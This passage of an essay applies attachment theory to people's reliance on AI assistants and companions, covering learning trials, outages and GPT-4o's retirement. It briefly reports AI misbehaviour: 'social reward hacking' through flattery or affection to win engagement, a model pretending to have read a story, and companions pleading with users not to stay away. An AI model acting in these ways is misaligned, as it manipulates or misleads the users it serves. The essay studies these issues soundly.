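How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. Working alone later, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like those who never had AI. The two groups had similar pretest scores. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone who cares about understanding fractions is more likely both to ask for a hint and to keep trying later.

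Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the help could have done harm. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary effort takes unreasonably long, and they miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. The second harm is very close to what a secure base is supposed to prevent, since a child who goes off and comes back learns, among other things, that he can manage.

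These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants earned the same even if they skipped fraction problems. Other trials involved people with more reason to learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat did much better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam than students without AI. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. André Barcaui (2025) gave Brazilian undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the rest. In research at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67%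 for those without one.

AI can also teach people well. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) built a physics tutor that took Harvard students through problems one step at a time, and the students learned more in less time than they did in an active-learning class. The results suggest that people do worse alone when the AI has done the part of the work they would have learned from. They don't show that help from AI makes people less capable in general.

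None of these trials provides much evidence about felt security, because participants had no bond with the assistant and the researchers didn't ask whether having it nearby made them braver. A chatbot that fails to teach someone fractions could still give them the confidence to enrol in a maths course.

### Whether users see more of other people

For someone who uses Replika to feel less alone, the relevant exploration is usually social. If the app is a secure base, its users should call more friends and go to more parties, or at least dread parties less.

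Some evidence suggests that support from AI leads to independent activity. In the survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. Practising a conversation before having it is a good example of what a secure base is for. But the survey didn't establish whether the teenagers then had the conversation, and a third of them had at some point chosen a companion over a person for something important or serious. In another study that De Freitas cites, people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported that it had more effect on how they interacted with other people. These effects were also self-reported, and people who tend to see a personality in a companion may also tend to believe that it improves their lives.

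*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

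The assigned conditions made only modest differences. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Voice seemed better than text at first, though the advantage faded among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that, regardless of condition, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

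However, participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so this pattern isn't experimental evidence that use causes isolation. Someone whose friends are away, for example, will have more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. The trial also had no control group without AI, as De Freitas points out, so it can't show whether the average participant would have seen more of other people without a chatbot.

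*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to the question by examining human contact as a link between companion use and well-being. It distinguishes how much a companion is part of someone's daily life, how much they treat it as a companion, and how much they confide in it. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less interaction with people, as we would expect if time with a companion displaces time with friends. This result comes from patterns of use rather than from assigning people to a companion, so it has the same problem as the findings on heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

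The evidence for displacement looks somewhat stronger than the evidence for a secure base, mainly because it comes from more people and better measures. A trial that randomly assigned lonely people to receive an AI companion or nothing, then counted the friends they saw over the next six months, would be far more informative than either.

### A student and two assistants

Suppose Lena, a first-year maths student, has to prove that certain numbers are irrational, meaning that they can't be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. She starts the first proof without trouble, assuming that √2 equals a/b in lowest terms and squaring both sides to get a² = 2b², but then can't see what to do next. The table compares what happens when she uses an assistant that supplies answers and when she uses one that helps her try again.

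| Round | Assistant that supplies the answer | Assistant that supports another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. √2 | It writes out the rest. Since a² is even, a is even, so a = 2c. Then b² = 2c², so b is even too, and a/b wasn't in lowest terms. Lena follows every line. | It confirms that her start is right and asks what a² = 2b² implies about a. She sees that a is even, needs one more prompt to write a = 2c, and finishes. |
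| 2. √3 | She pastes in the question straight away. | She gets to a² = 3b² and asks whether "divisible by 3" can replace "even". It suggests squaring numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 2. She finds that neither square is divisible by 3, so the idea works. |
| 3. √6 | She pastes in the question. | She writes the whole proof and asks only for a check. |
| 4. √2 + √3 | She pastes in the question. | She is stuck for twenty minutes and comes back. It asks what squaring the number would give. She gets 5 + 2√6 and sees that √6 would have to be rational, which she has already ruled out. |
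| 5. log₂3, in an exam | She remembers to assume that the number is a/b, but has never got past that point by herself, and moves on to the next question. | She writes 2ᵃ = 3ᵇ and notices that one side is even and the other odd. |

The fifth round is a guess, but it fits Bastani's exam results. The right-hand column follows the exploration-reassurance cycle. Lena goes off, comes back when she is stuck or unsure, gets just enough help to continue, and stays away longer the next time. By the third round she is only checking back, like a toddler glancing at his mother from the sandpit. When the problem gets harder in the fourth, she returns for real help. This isn't a sign of failure, because a good secure base stays available however far someone has progressed.

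The assistant on the left does nothing obviously wrong in the first round. Research on teaching, going back to work by John Sweller and Graham Cooper in the 1980s, has found that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with problems they don't know how to approach. If Lena had been unable to start, showing her the full proof might have been better. But the assistant does the same thing in every round, so she has no reason to attempt the second proof before asking for it.

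It also depends on what Lena wants. If she were an economist writing a footnote who needed to know that log₂3 is irrational, the questions about remainders would be a nuisance. An assistant needs to know, or ask, what the proof is for to choose well between the two columns.

### What providers ask of their models

In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it, Claude should just write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support and also show that it cares about the person having other people to turn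 to. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because it does them good, as a trusted friend does.

This comes close to Feeney's view, because Claude accepts the dependence and helps the person have a life beyond it. The difficulty is that Claude must judge what a user would endorse "on reflection" when it may have known them for only three messages. At midnight, with the problem sheet due at nine, Lena would probably endorse getting the answer, but she would not endorse it once she was in the exam.

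OpenAI concentrates more on emotional reliance. In October 2025 it updated the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, with a section on real-world ties. Under this section, the assistant should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. That month OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It reported that on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would test future models for emotional reliance before releasing them.

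In July 2025, OpenAI released a study mode in which ChatGPT asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. Students can turn it off at any time, and the temptation to do so is strongest when a problem gets hard. Liu and colleagues expect measures of this kind to help only marginally, because the temptation to hand over the work remains.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing any numbers, but they measure what the model writes, and testing for a secure base requires knowing what the user does next. ChatGPT could suggest calling a friend in every one of those difficult conversations, and it's possible that no user would call. The share of people showing signs of attachment doesn't measure harm either, because on Feeney's account some of those 1.2 million people could be getting support that makes them more independent.

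Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 for what they call socioaffective alignment. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its users or developers want. They argue that this definition is too simple when the system has a continuing relationship with a user, because the relationship changes what the user wants. Someone who talks to an AI companion every night may come to prefer it to friends, and the companion then satisfies a preference it helped create. Kirk and her colleagues worry about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery or affection to get higher ratings or longer conversations in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. They want providers to judge these relationships by whether they support people's basic needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others.

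This improves on counting satisfied users. The need for competence corresponds roughly to Lena's exam, and the need for connection to the lonely user's friends. But it doesn't settle who decides when these needs conflict. An evening with Replika may make a widow feel more connected but also keep her from the choir, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the app should mention the choir.

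### Whether tools are supposed to replace effort

One objection is that it is too much to expect software to make people more independent. People don't expect a washing machine to make them better at washing clothes by hand, and few drivers mind that they would struggle to navigate without their phone. If GPT-5 can do fractions, perhaps nobody needs to persist with them.

This is right about many tasks, and a drop in unaided performance is not in itself a harm. A tourist who uses Gemini to read menus doesn't need to become fluent. A translator who stops looking up words by hand may even explore more if she spends the saved time on a harder book. A fair test would therefore measure what people do with the time and effort the tool frees, as well as how they perform on the task it took over. If they use that time and effort to attempt other things they care about, the tool has supported their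 independence in one sense, even though it has reduced it in another.

The objection is less convincing when the skill is needed to learn another. Liu and colleagues point out that without fractions a student can't get far in algebra, however good the calculator. The objection is weakest for the uses of AI that make people talk about attachment in the first place. Nobody needs to know how to wash clothes by hand, but most people will at some point have to apologise to a friend or sit with bad news when no chatbot is available, and nobody else can be there in their place.

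A tool also differs from something that its provider presents as a friend or mentor. The washing machine's manufacturer doesn't claim that the machine wants its owner to flourish. If a provider claims this about an AI companion, it invites comparison with a good partner, and Feeney's results are then a reasonable standard for the companion.

### Whether independence is a Western ideal

A more serious objection is that prizing independence reflects the values of the people who developed the theory. In 2000 Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and colleagues argued that attachment theory treats Western, and especially American, ideals as universal. American parents and psychologists tend to see a secure child as one who explores and speaks up for himself. In Japan, the researchers argued, closeness to the mother leads less to exploration and more to *amae*, a comfortable dependence on another person's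 indulgence, and a competent person fits in with others and knows how to rely on them. If so, a Japanese user who depends more on other people after a year with an AI companion might be doing well.

The evidence in this section does little to answer them. The participants in Liu's experiments were American, and Feeney carried out her 2007 research in Pennsylvania. Children's attachment to blankets and other soft objects varies by country. Passman reports that 60% of American children become at least mildly attached to a soft object at some time, compared with 18% of Korean children and 5% of children in rural Italy. Among Korean-born children living in the United States, the figure is 34%. How families live evidently affects whether children use an object for security, although researchers have not established which aspects matter. The extent to which adults use chatbots for security probably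 varies by country too.

Other research suggests that the secure base applies across cultures more widely than Rothbaum and his colleagues thought. In 1995 Germán Posada and colleagues compared children in seven countries, including Japan, China and Colombia. They found that children in all of them used their mothers as a secure base, to differing degrees, and that mothers wanted them to. Waters and Cummings seem right to keep the secure base at the centre of the theory and go on testing it in other cultures.

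The objection shows that "doing better alone" is too narrow a test. The abilities people need without an AI system depend on the life they want, and in many places that means taking a full part in a family or a workplace. But this changes the test less than it might seem, because Rothbaum and his colleagues were defending dependence between people who have duties to one another, and a user has no such relationship with Replika. If a son in Osaka confides in an app and so stops asking his mother for advice, he has become more independent of her, which counts against the app by the standard of *amae*.

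## Separation protest: reactions to outages and retired models

A secure base works because a person expects it to be there when they return. When it isn't, attachment theory predicts separation distress, the feeling of having lost access to an attachment figure against one's will, and separation protest, behaviour meant to get the figure back. Researchers have many chances to look for both among users of AI systems, because servers fail and providers retire models that some users still want.

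### Protest, despair and detachment

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, British hospitals and residential nurseries often let parents visit young children only rarely. James Robertson watched what happened to the children, and he and Bowlby described a sequence that was common between the ages of about fifteen and thirty months:

1. Protest. The child cries loudly, shakes his cot and looks eagerly towards any sight or sound that might be his mother. This can last from a few hours to a week or more.
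2. Despair. He still wants her but seems to be losing hope. He cries less, moves little and asks for nothing. Hospital staff often thought that a child in this state was settling in.
3. Detachment. He takes an interest in toys and nurses again and seems to have recovered. But when his mother visits, he hardly seems to know her.

Bowlby thought protest had a purpose. Crying tells a mother where her child is, and searching may lead him to her. If he is angry with her when she returns, she may be less likely to leave again. Most separations are temporary, so a child who protests will usually get his mother back. Bowlby thought this was why people go on searching even after a death, when searching can't work.

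If reactions to outages and retired models are a form of separation protest, people should protest most while the loss still seems reversible. A company can restore a retired model as long as it keeps a copy, so users have a reason to keep protesting long after a bereaved person would have lost hope.

### What else looks like protest

Suppose Replika goes down for an evening. One user had been looking forward to a chat and is disappointed. Another was halfway through practising for a job interview and is annoyed. A third talks to it every night to get to sleep, and becomes restless and irritable. A fourth misses the companion she has confided in for two years and keeps trying to reach it. All four might post the same complaint on Reddit, but their other behaviour would probably differ.

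| Reaction | What the person misses | If someone offers an equally good substitute | When access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Something pleasant | They accept it | They enjoy it, or have lost interest |
| Annoyance at a broken tool | The means to finish a task | They accept it and carry on | They go back to the task |
| Drug-like withdrawal | An effect they have come to need | They feel relief if it has the same effect | They feel relief, then want more when the effect wears off |
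| Separation protest | A particular figure | They refuse it, or take some comfort from it and keep searching | They cling, or are angry or cold, and in time usually settle |

The best single test of whether a protest reflects attachment is to offer a substitute. A smoker who runs out of one brand of cigarettes will accept another, but a toddler whose mother has left the room won't usually accept a stranger who is just as kind. It also helps to see whether the effort is directed at the missing figure. In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, researchers had to rule out that leashed wolves were simply stressed and trying to escape the stranger holding them. The wolves pulled and gazed towards where their handler was hiding, and not in other directions. By the same reasoning, a user who keeps reloading Replika during an outage is behaving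 more like someone separated from an attachment figure than a user who opens ChatGPT instead is.

Symptoms are much less useful for telling withdrawal from separation, because restlessness, anxiety and poor sleep occur in both. The two may also share some biology. In 1978 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that low doses of morphine reduced the crying of puppies that had been left alone. A user who says that losing a chatbot feels like withdrawal may be describing the feeling accurately, but the description doesn't establish what caused it.

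### Separation from mobile phones

Phones make a good comparison because many people hate to be without theirs, but few would call a phone an attachment figure. In 2017 Veronika Konok and colleagues adapted the Strange Situation, replacing the mother with the participant's phone. Some participants kept their own phone, some had it replaced with an unfamiliar one, and some had no phone. Digital Trends reports that the researchers locked the participants' phones in a cabinet, and that people without their phone tended to stand near the cabinet. They also fidgeted and scratched their faces more, and their heart rates were less steady.

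The results for the unfamiliar phone count against comparing people standing by the cabinet to toddlers waiting at the door, though the behaviors look much alike. In *Attachment Theory and Smartphone Use* (2020), Shay reports that people with no phone differed from people with their own phone in proximity seeking, fidgeting and reactions to words about separation. People with an unfamiliar phone did not differ significantly from people with their own phone on any of these measures. If participants had been attached to their own phones, someone else's should have been little help. This evidence is only suggestive, since the experiment may have missed a real but small difference.

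Shay repeated the comparison with the same three groups and found that taking the phone away had no significant effect on people's self-reported anxiety or attachment. He didn't record whether they fidgeted or stood near their phones, so the two experiments may not conflict.

Konok told reporters that a phone matters because it "represents our other social connections". Interviews in *Exploring reasons and coping strategies among nursing students with nomophobia* support this. One student feared that a girlfriend would be angry about unanswered messages, and another worried about being unable to reach an unstable friend.

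This explanation accounts for some distress at losing access to ChatGPT, which may hold a user's half-finished essay and the plan for tomorrow's meeting. It doesn't account for distress at losing an AI companion, because a companion doesn't connect its user to anyone else.

### An outage at Character.AI

Character.AI is a companion service where users talk to a wide range of characters. Its main Reddit forum has about 2.5 million members, who normally write around 33 posts an hour. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that during one outage, posting rose to about a thousand posts in an hour, more than 30 times the average. The posts also became more negative. Many users described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness, and some said they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities. Others asked fellow users for support.

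Although posts rose thirtyfold, a thousand posts could come from at most 0.04% of the forum's members. People also visit forums during an outage to ask whether the service has failed for everyone, so the forum of an online game or a bank would probably see a surge too. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects feeling for the characters.

The descriptions of withdrawal are more informative, because people rarely lose sleep when an ordinary service, such as a bank's website, goes down. But the outage cut off every character at once, so researchers couldn't see whether a user who missed one character would have accepted another. The posts are good evidence that some people depend on Character.AI. To show attachment, researchers would need to know what the same people did during the outage, such as whether they opened a rival app, and how they behaved when their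 usual character came back.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

The largest protest so far concerned a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT (dates from Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

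In late September 2025, between GPT-4o's return and its retirement, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. The change matters for attachment theory because someone who used GPT-4o as a safe haven could lose access to it just when they were upset and had turned to it.

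#### What the August protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a relationship with GPT-4o, for example by calling it a friend or mourning it. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as having built a business around it. Both percentages include the 6% of posts that did both, and most posts did neither.

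Some of the posts closely resembled textbook descriptions of attachment. One user wrote, "4o was my safe haven." Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone else was in "full grief mode" and wished they could have said goodbye.

Others were simply complaining about a worse product. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users received new models, a fiction writer said that GPT-4o noticed symbolism unprompted, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments on the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One commenter had cried all morning over losing a friend, and another calmly noted that performance was better on some tasks and worse on others.

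*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the movement as grief at a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. This distinction seems too sharp, because people can grieve a loss and also be right that they have no practical replacement. Lai's figures suggest that both motives were common, and some users clearly had both.

Lai also found a third motive, anger at having no choice. She used word lists to find posts that described the change as forced or imposed. About 52% of these 31 posts demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the rest, but they were no more likely than other posts to express grief. The 52% figure is rough because the sample is so small, and the word lists missed many relevant posts. Still, psychologists have long known that people resist when someone takes away an option, even one they didn't care much about. A demand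 for GPT-4o's return might therefore show attachment to GPT-4o or only dislike of OpenAI's decision.

#### A protest that worked once

Bowlby thought that a child's protest serves to bring back an absent caregiver, and the events of August 2025 fit this view well. Users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and the company brought it back. A toddler cries to his mother directly, but #Keep4o users had to appeal to the company that had taken the model away. They were more like a child in hospital who pleads with the nurse to fetch his mother.

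A successful protest should make people protest more the next time. Wu collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and the end of March 2026. Posting first peaked in August, rose again at several later changes, and was highest around the final retirement in February. OpenAI didn't give way this time, and posting gradually declined.

The second wave may have been larger because users had learned that protest works, because a permanent loss upset them more, or because the movement had become better organised. The decline afterwards is just as ambiguous, since users may have despaired, found another model or grown tired of posting. Robertson could follow one child from protest to despair to detachment, but we can't tell from a count of posts what happened to any particular user.

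Users also kept posting after they got GPT-4o back in August, which resembles a reunited child's fear of losing his mother again. But the users had good reason for their fear, since they did lose the model again.

In Wu's data, only 2.3% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% cited trust or the relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. These figures suggest that people were refusing a substitute, but the hashtag selects for such people, because someone who switched to Claude in August and liked it had no reason to keep posting #Keep4o.

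Users who rejected GPT-5 had not been offered a close match for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that nobody could recreate GPT-4o's character, because a model's personality varies with chance events in each training run. The users' refusal therefore doesn't show whether they would have accepted a new model that behaved the same as GPT-4o.

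### Randomised trials of relationship-seeking AI

People who post about losing a chatbot are self-selected, so they may not represent users in general. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 3,534 British adults and randomly assigned them to versions of one model that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user.

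Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal processing rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can often persuade a model to ignore its instructions. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it produces each word. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to make relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one of these layers and less likely when subtracted. If *h* is the model's list at that layer and *v* is the steering vector, the altered model uses *h* + λ*v*. The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

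With λ at 1, the model was humorous and personal, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, while at −1 it was formal and impersonal. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model, a version of Meta's Llama, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics, with a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

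#### Sadness and goodbyes

The main trial measured separation distress by asking people every Friday to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) scored about 6 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). Scores rose by about 2 points a week on average, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model.

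This is a weak proxy for separation distress. In the first three weeks, participants knew the model would be back on Monday, so they hadn't lost it. Someone can also be sad that a pleasant routine is over without being attached to the model. The item asked only about a feeling, so it couldn't measure protest, which would involve trying to get the model back. The rise in the final week is more persuasive because the loss was then real, but participants expected it and had agreed to it when they joined.

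At the end of the month-long trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. About 44% did so, and their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 for the others. Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes, since people also say "please" to chatbots. But the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in the one-session trial. The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

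The goodbyes are better evidence than the sadness scores because they are actions. But a person who says goodbye accepts that the other is leaving, which is nearly the opposite of protest. Robertson's toddlers, by contrast, shook their cots. A stronger test would interrupt some people's access without warning in the third week, offer half of them an unfamiliar model with the same value of λ, and record how often each group tried to reach the original.

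The results for memory are also evidence against a tie to a particular figure. If people were becoming attached to a partner who knew them, those whose model remembered them should have become more attached. Memory had little effect on most of the outcomes, even though participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. But four weeks of short, scheduled conversations may have been too little for a shared history to matter.

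#### Liking less and wanting more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it. A gambler may enjoy the machines less each year but want to play them more. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people's use of AI models and found part of it. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell while ratings of the others rose. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose, and people who had used a relationship-seeking model were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

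The researchers then sorted individual participants by whether their liking and their wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23% who liked the model less but wanted it more as showing signs of dependence. A relationship-seeking model produced about one extra case for every 23 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding model. A relationship-seeking model discussing emotional topics produced about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding model discussing politics.

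"Signs of dependence" is a strong term for this group. The study sorted people only by the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counted the same as someone with large changes. It also measured "wanting" only by the weekly sadness score, which tended to rise for everyone as the study neared its end. Because this affected every group, the differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than the 23%.

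Sadness, engagement and interest in future companionship were all highest at a relationship-seeking level (λ) of about 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking model put some people off. With most addictive drugs, by contrast, a larger dose usually creates more dependence. This difference is not very reassuring, because when the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models, the typical one released in 2025 behaved as if λ were about 0.3, not far below the peak.

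A month of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or their social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. Conversations improved people's mood at the time, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. An attachment doesn't have to improve wellbeing, as resistant babies show, so the lack of improvement is little evidence about whether anyone was attached. But it weakens the case that the growing sadness came with some benefit that made up for it.

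### Designing better endings

If losing an AI companion can hurt this much, providers could at least handle the ending better. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied how people on five Reddit forums described endings ranging from model updates to users deleting the app themselves. They used a language model to find about 86,500 posts that seemed relevant and read around 800 of them closely.

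Users who gave their companion a name and called it "he" or "she" tended to write about grief, while those who wrote about it as a service tended to be annoyed. The researchers used the same posts to judge how users saw the companion and how they reacted to losing it, so this pattern could partly reflect how expressively people write. Users who thought the loss was reversible kept trying to undo it. One repeatedly fed archives of old conversations into a chatbot, expecting each time that the companion would "glitch, and die again". Users who thought the loss was final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

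This is close to what Bowlby would have predicted, since protest makes sense only while the attachment figure might return. The family therapist Pauline Boss coined the term "ambiguous loss" for cases such as soldiers missing in action, whose families can neither expect them home nor mourn them. Users are in a similar position when a companion app still opens but the companion no longer behaves as it did.

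People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, though not always. One married man uninstalled a role-playing app because it was taking over his life, and then felt empty and "broken". People who choose to leave are more likely to be ready to, so a button that ends the relationship might not help other users as much.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for companion apps:

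- Give users a clear ending, so that they aren't left wondering whether the companion might return.
- Help them get on with their lives instead of dwelling on the loss.
- Mark role-play clearly as fiction, and use it for practice.
- Leave users better able to form relationships with other people.

One of their prototypes is a companion shaped like a small cloud, with a fixed lifespan that the user knows from the start. These designs are illustrations, and only a trial could show whether they reduce grief. A provider that profits when users stay, and whose companion may plead with them not to leave, also has little reason to adopt these designs.

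Many #Keep4o users wanted GPT-4o itself rather than a better farewell, so Lai suggests giving people archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. But people also have a reason to keep trying to recover a model if it might come back. Restoring GPT-4o for six months may have spared some users a painful loss and given others half a year of worry. If a provider has decided to retire a model for good, giving users a firm date is probably kinder than making a vague promise.

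Robertson's later work suggests another approach. In the late 1960s he and his wife Joyce fostered four young children, one at a time, while each child's mother was in hospital. They got to know each child beforehand, kept to familiar routines and talked about the mother. The children were upset at times but coped much better than John, a toddler whom the Robertsons filmed as he deteriorated over nine days in a residential nursery. For a model due to be retired, the equivalent would be letting users get to know its successor while the old model is still available.

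OpenAI came close to this, perhaps by accident, because many paying users had access to both GPT-4o and GPT-5 for about six months. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The overlap may have helped many people move on quietly, but it didn't satisfy the users who protested in February.

### How far protest shows attachment

In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with one that had done better in taste tests. By June its hotline was receiving about 1,500 calls a day. A psychiatrist the company had hired to listen in reportedly said that some callers sounded as if they were discussing a death in the family. Coca-Cola brought the old recipe back after 79 days. The callers refused a substitute, used the language of grief and campaigned until they got their drink back, though hardly any of them can have relied on Coke for protection.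 This makes it harder to treat the similar #Keep4o protests of August 2025 as proof of attachment.

Protest shows that people value something and don't want the replacement. In Ainsworth's terms, it is evidence of two features of an affectional bond, distress at separation and preference for one individual, but not of the remaining criterion, seeking security from that individual. Silence proves little either, because avoidant babies are attached but protest little when separated. Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may likewise never have posted about losing it.

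Reunions might reveal more than separations, as they do in the Strange Situation. In August 2025, many people regained access to GPT-4o within days of losing it. Any who were attached to it should have talked to it more than usual at first, especially when upset, and then gradually returned to their old habits. Those who had only missed a good tool should have gone straight back to their work. OpenAI's logs could show which happened, but outside researchers have had to study reactions to the model's removal, because that is what people posted about.

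Until someone studies how users reacted when they were reunited with a model, the best evidence for attachment in these posts is what users said about life before the loss. One person wrote that GPT-4o "calms me down" when depressed, which describes a safe haven. Another said that Rui couldn't exist without GPT-4o, which suggests a specific, irreplaceable figure. Both statements, if true of the same person, would be much stronger evidence of attachment than signing petitions.

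## Unequal power between user, AI system and company

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users could complain and petition, but only OpenAI could decide whether to keep the model. This imbalance doesn't rule out a comparison with attachment, because Bowlby built inequality into the theory. He described an attachment figure as someone the attached person usually sees as "stronger and/or wiser". A baby can't feed himself, leave home or choose another mother. He has far less power in relation to her than a Replika user has in relation to Replika's provider, yet he still becomes attached to her.

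Adults who are attached to each other take turns being the stronger one, depending on who is ill or frightened. A man who asks Claude about a lump in his neck may well see it as wiser than himself, at least on that subject. An objection based on unequal power therefore has to rest on something more specific, such as who holds the power, what they gain from it, and whether the weaker party ever becomes an equal.

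### Growing towards a partnership

A one-year-old adjusts his movements to keep his mother within reach. Bowlby thought that from about the third birthday a child starts to understand that his mother has goals and plans of her own, and tries to change them. Bowlby called the resulting relationship a goal-corrected partnership. A four-year-old whose mother is going out to post a letter can ask to come too, or agree to wait if she promises to be back before his programme ends. Each takes the other's plans into account, and either may give way.

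Annette Baier, who drew the distinction between trust and reliance, makes a similar point in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She compares an infant's total dependence on its parents to a believer's dependence on God. But parents, unlike God, are vulnerable to the child. The child's power over them is tiny at first and grows until the parents are old and may need care themselves.

A Replika user's power may not grow in this way. After two years she knows the persona's habits well, but she has no more say over the next update than she had on her first day. By then the provider has a two-year record of what she has confided. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that more than 90% sold user data to third parties. The gap in power between her and the provider may therefore widen as she becomes more attached.

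Patients don't usually become more equal in power to their surgeons either, and people don't generally see this as a fault in surgery. A user could also become more capable in the rest of her life without gaining any influence over the provider. According to *Baier's Hume*, Baier later thought that trust goes wrong where powerful people want to hold on to their power and "to prevent inferiors from advancing". By that standard, a provider abuses a user's trust if it works to keep her dependent, but not merely because she fails to catch up.

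### Power over the persona

In one respect, a user has far more power over an AI persona than a child has over his mother. She can rewrite the persona's backstory, ask for a different reply, wipe the stored notes or delete the persona. Muldoon and Parke describe a study of Reddit posts in which men enjoyed "training" their Replikas into ideal girlfriends but also wanted them to show a little spontaneity and sass. These men apparently wanted some resistance within limits that they set, whereas a child can't set limits on how his mother resists him.

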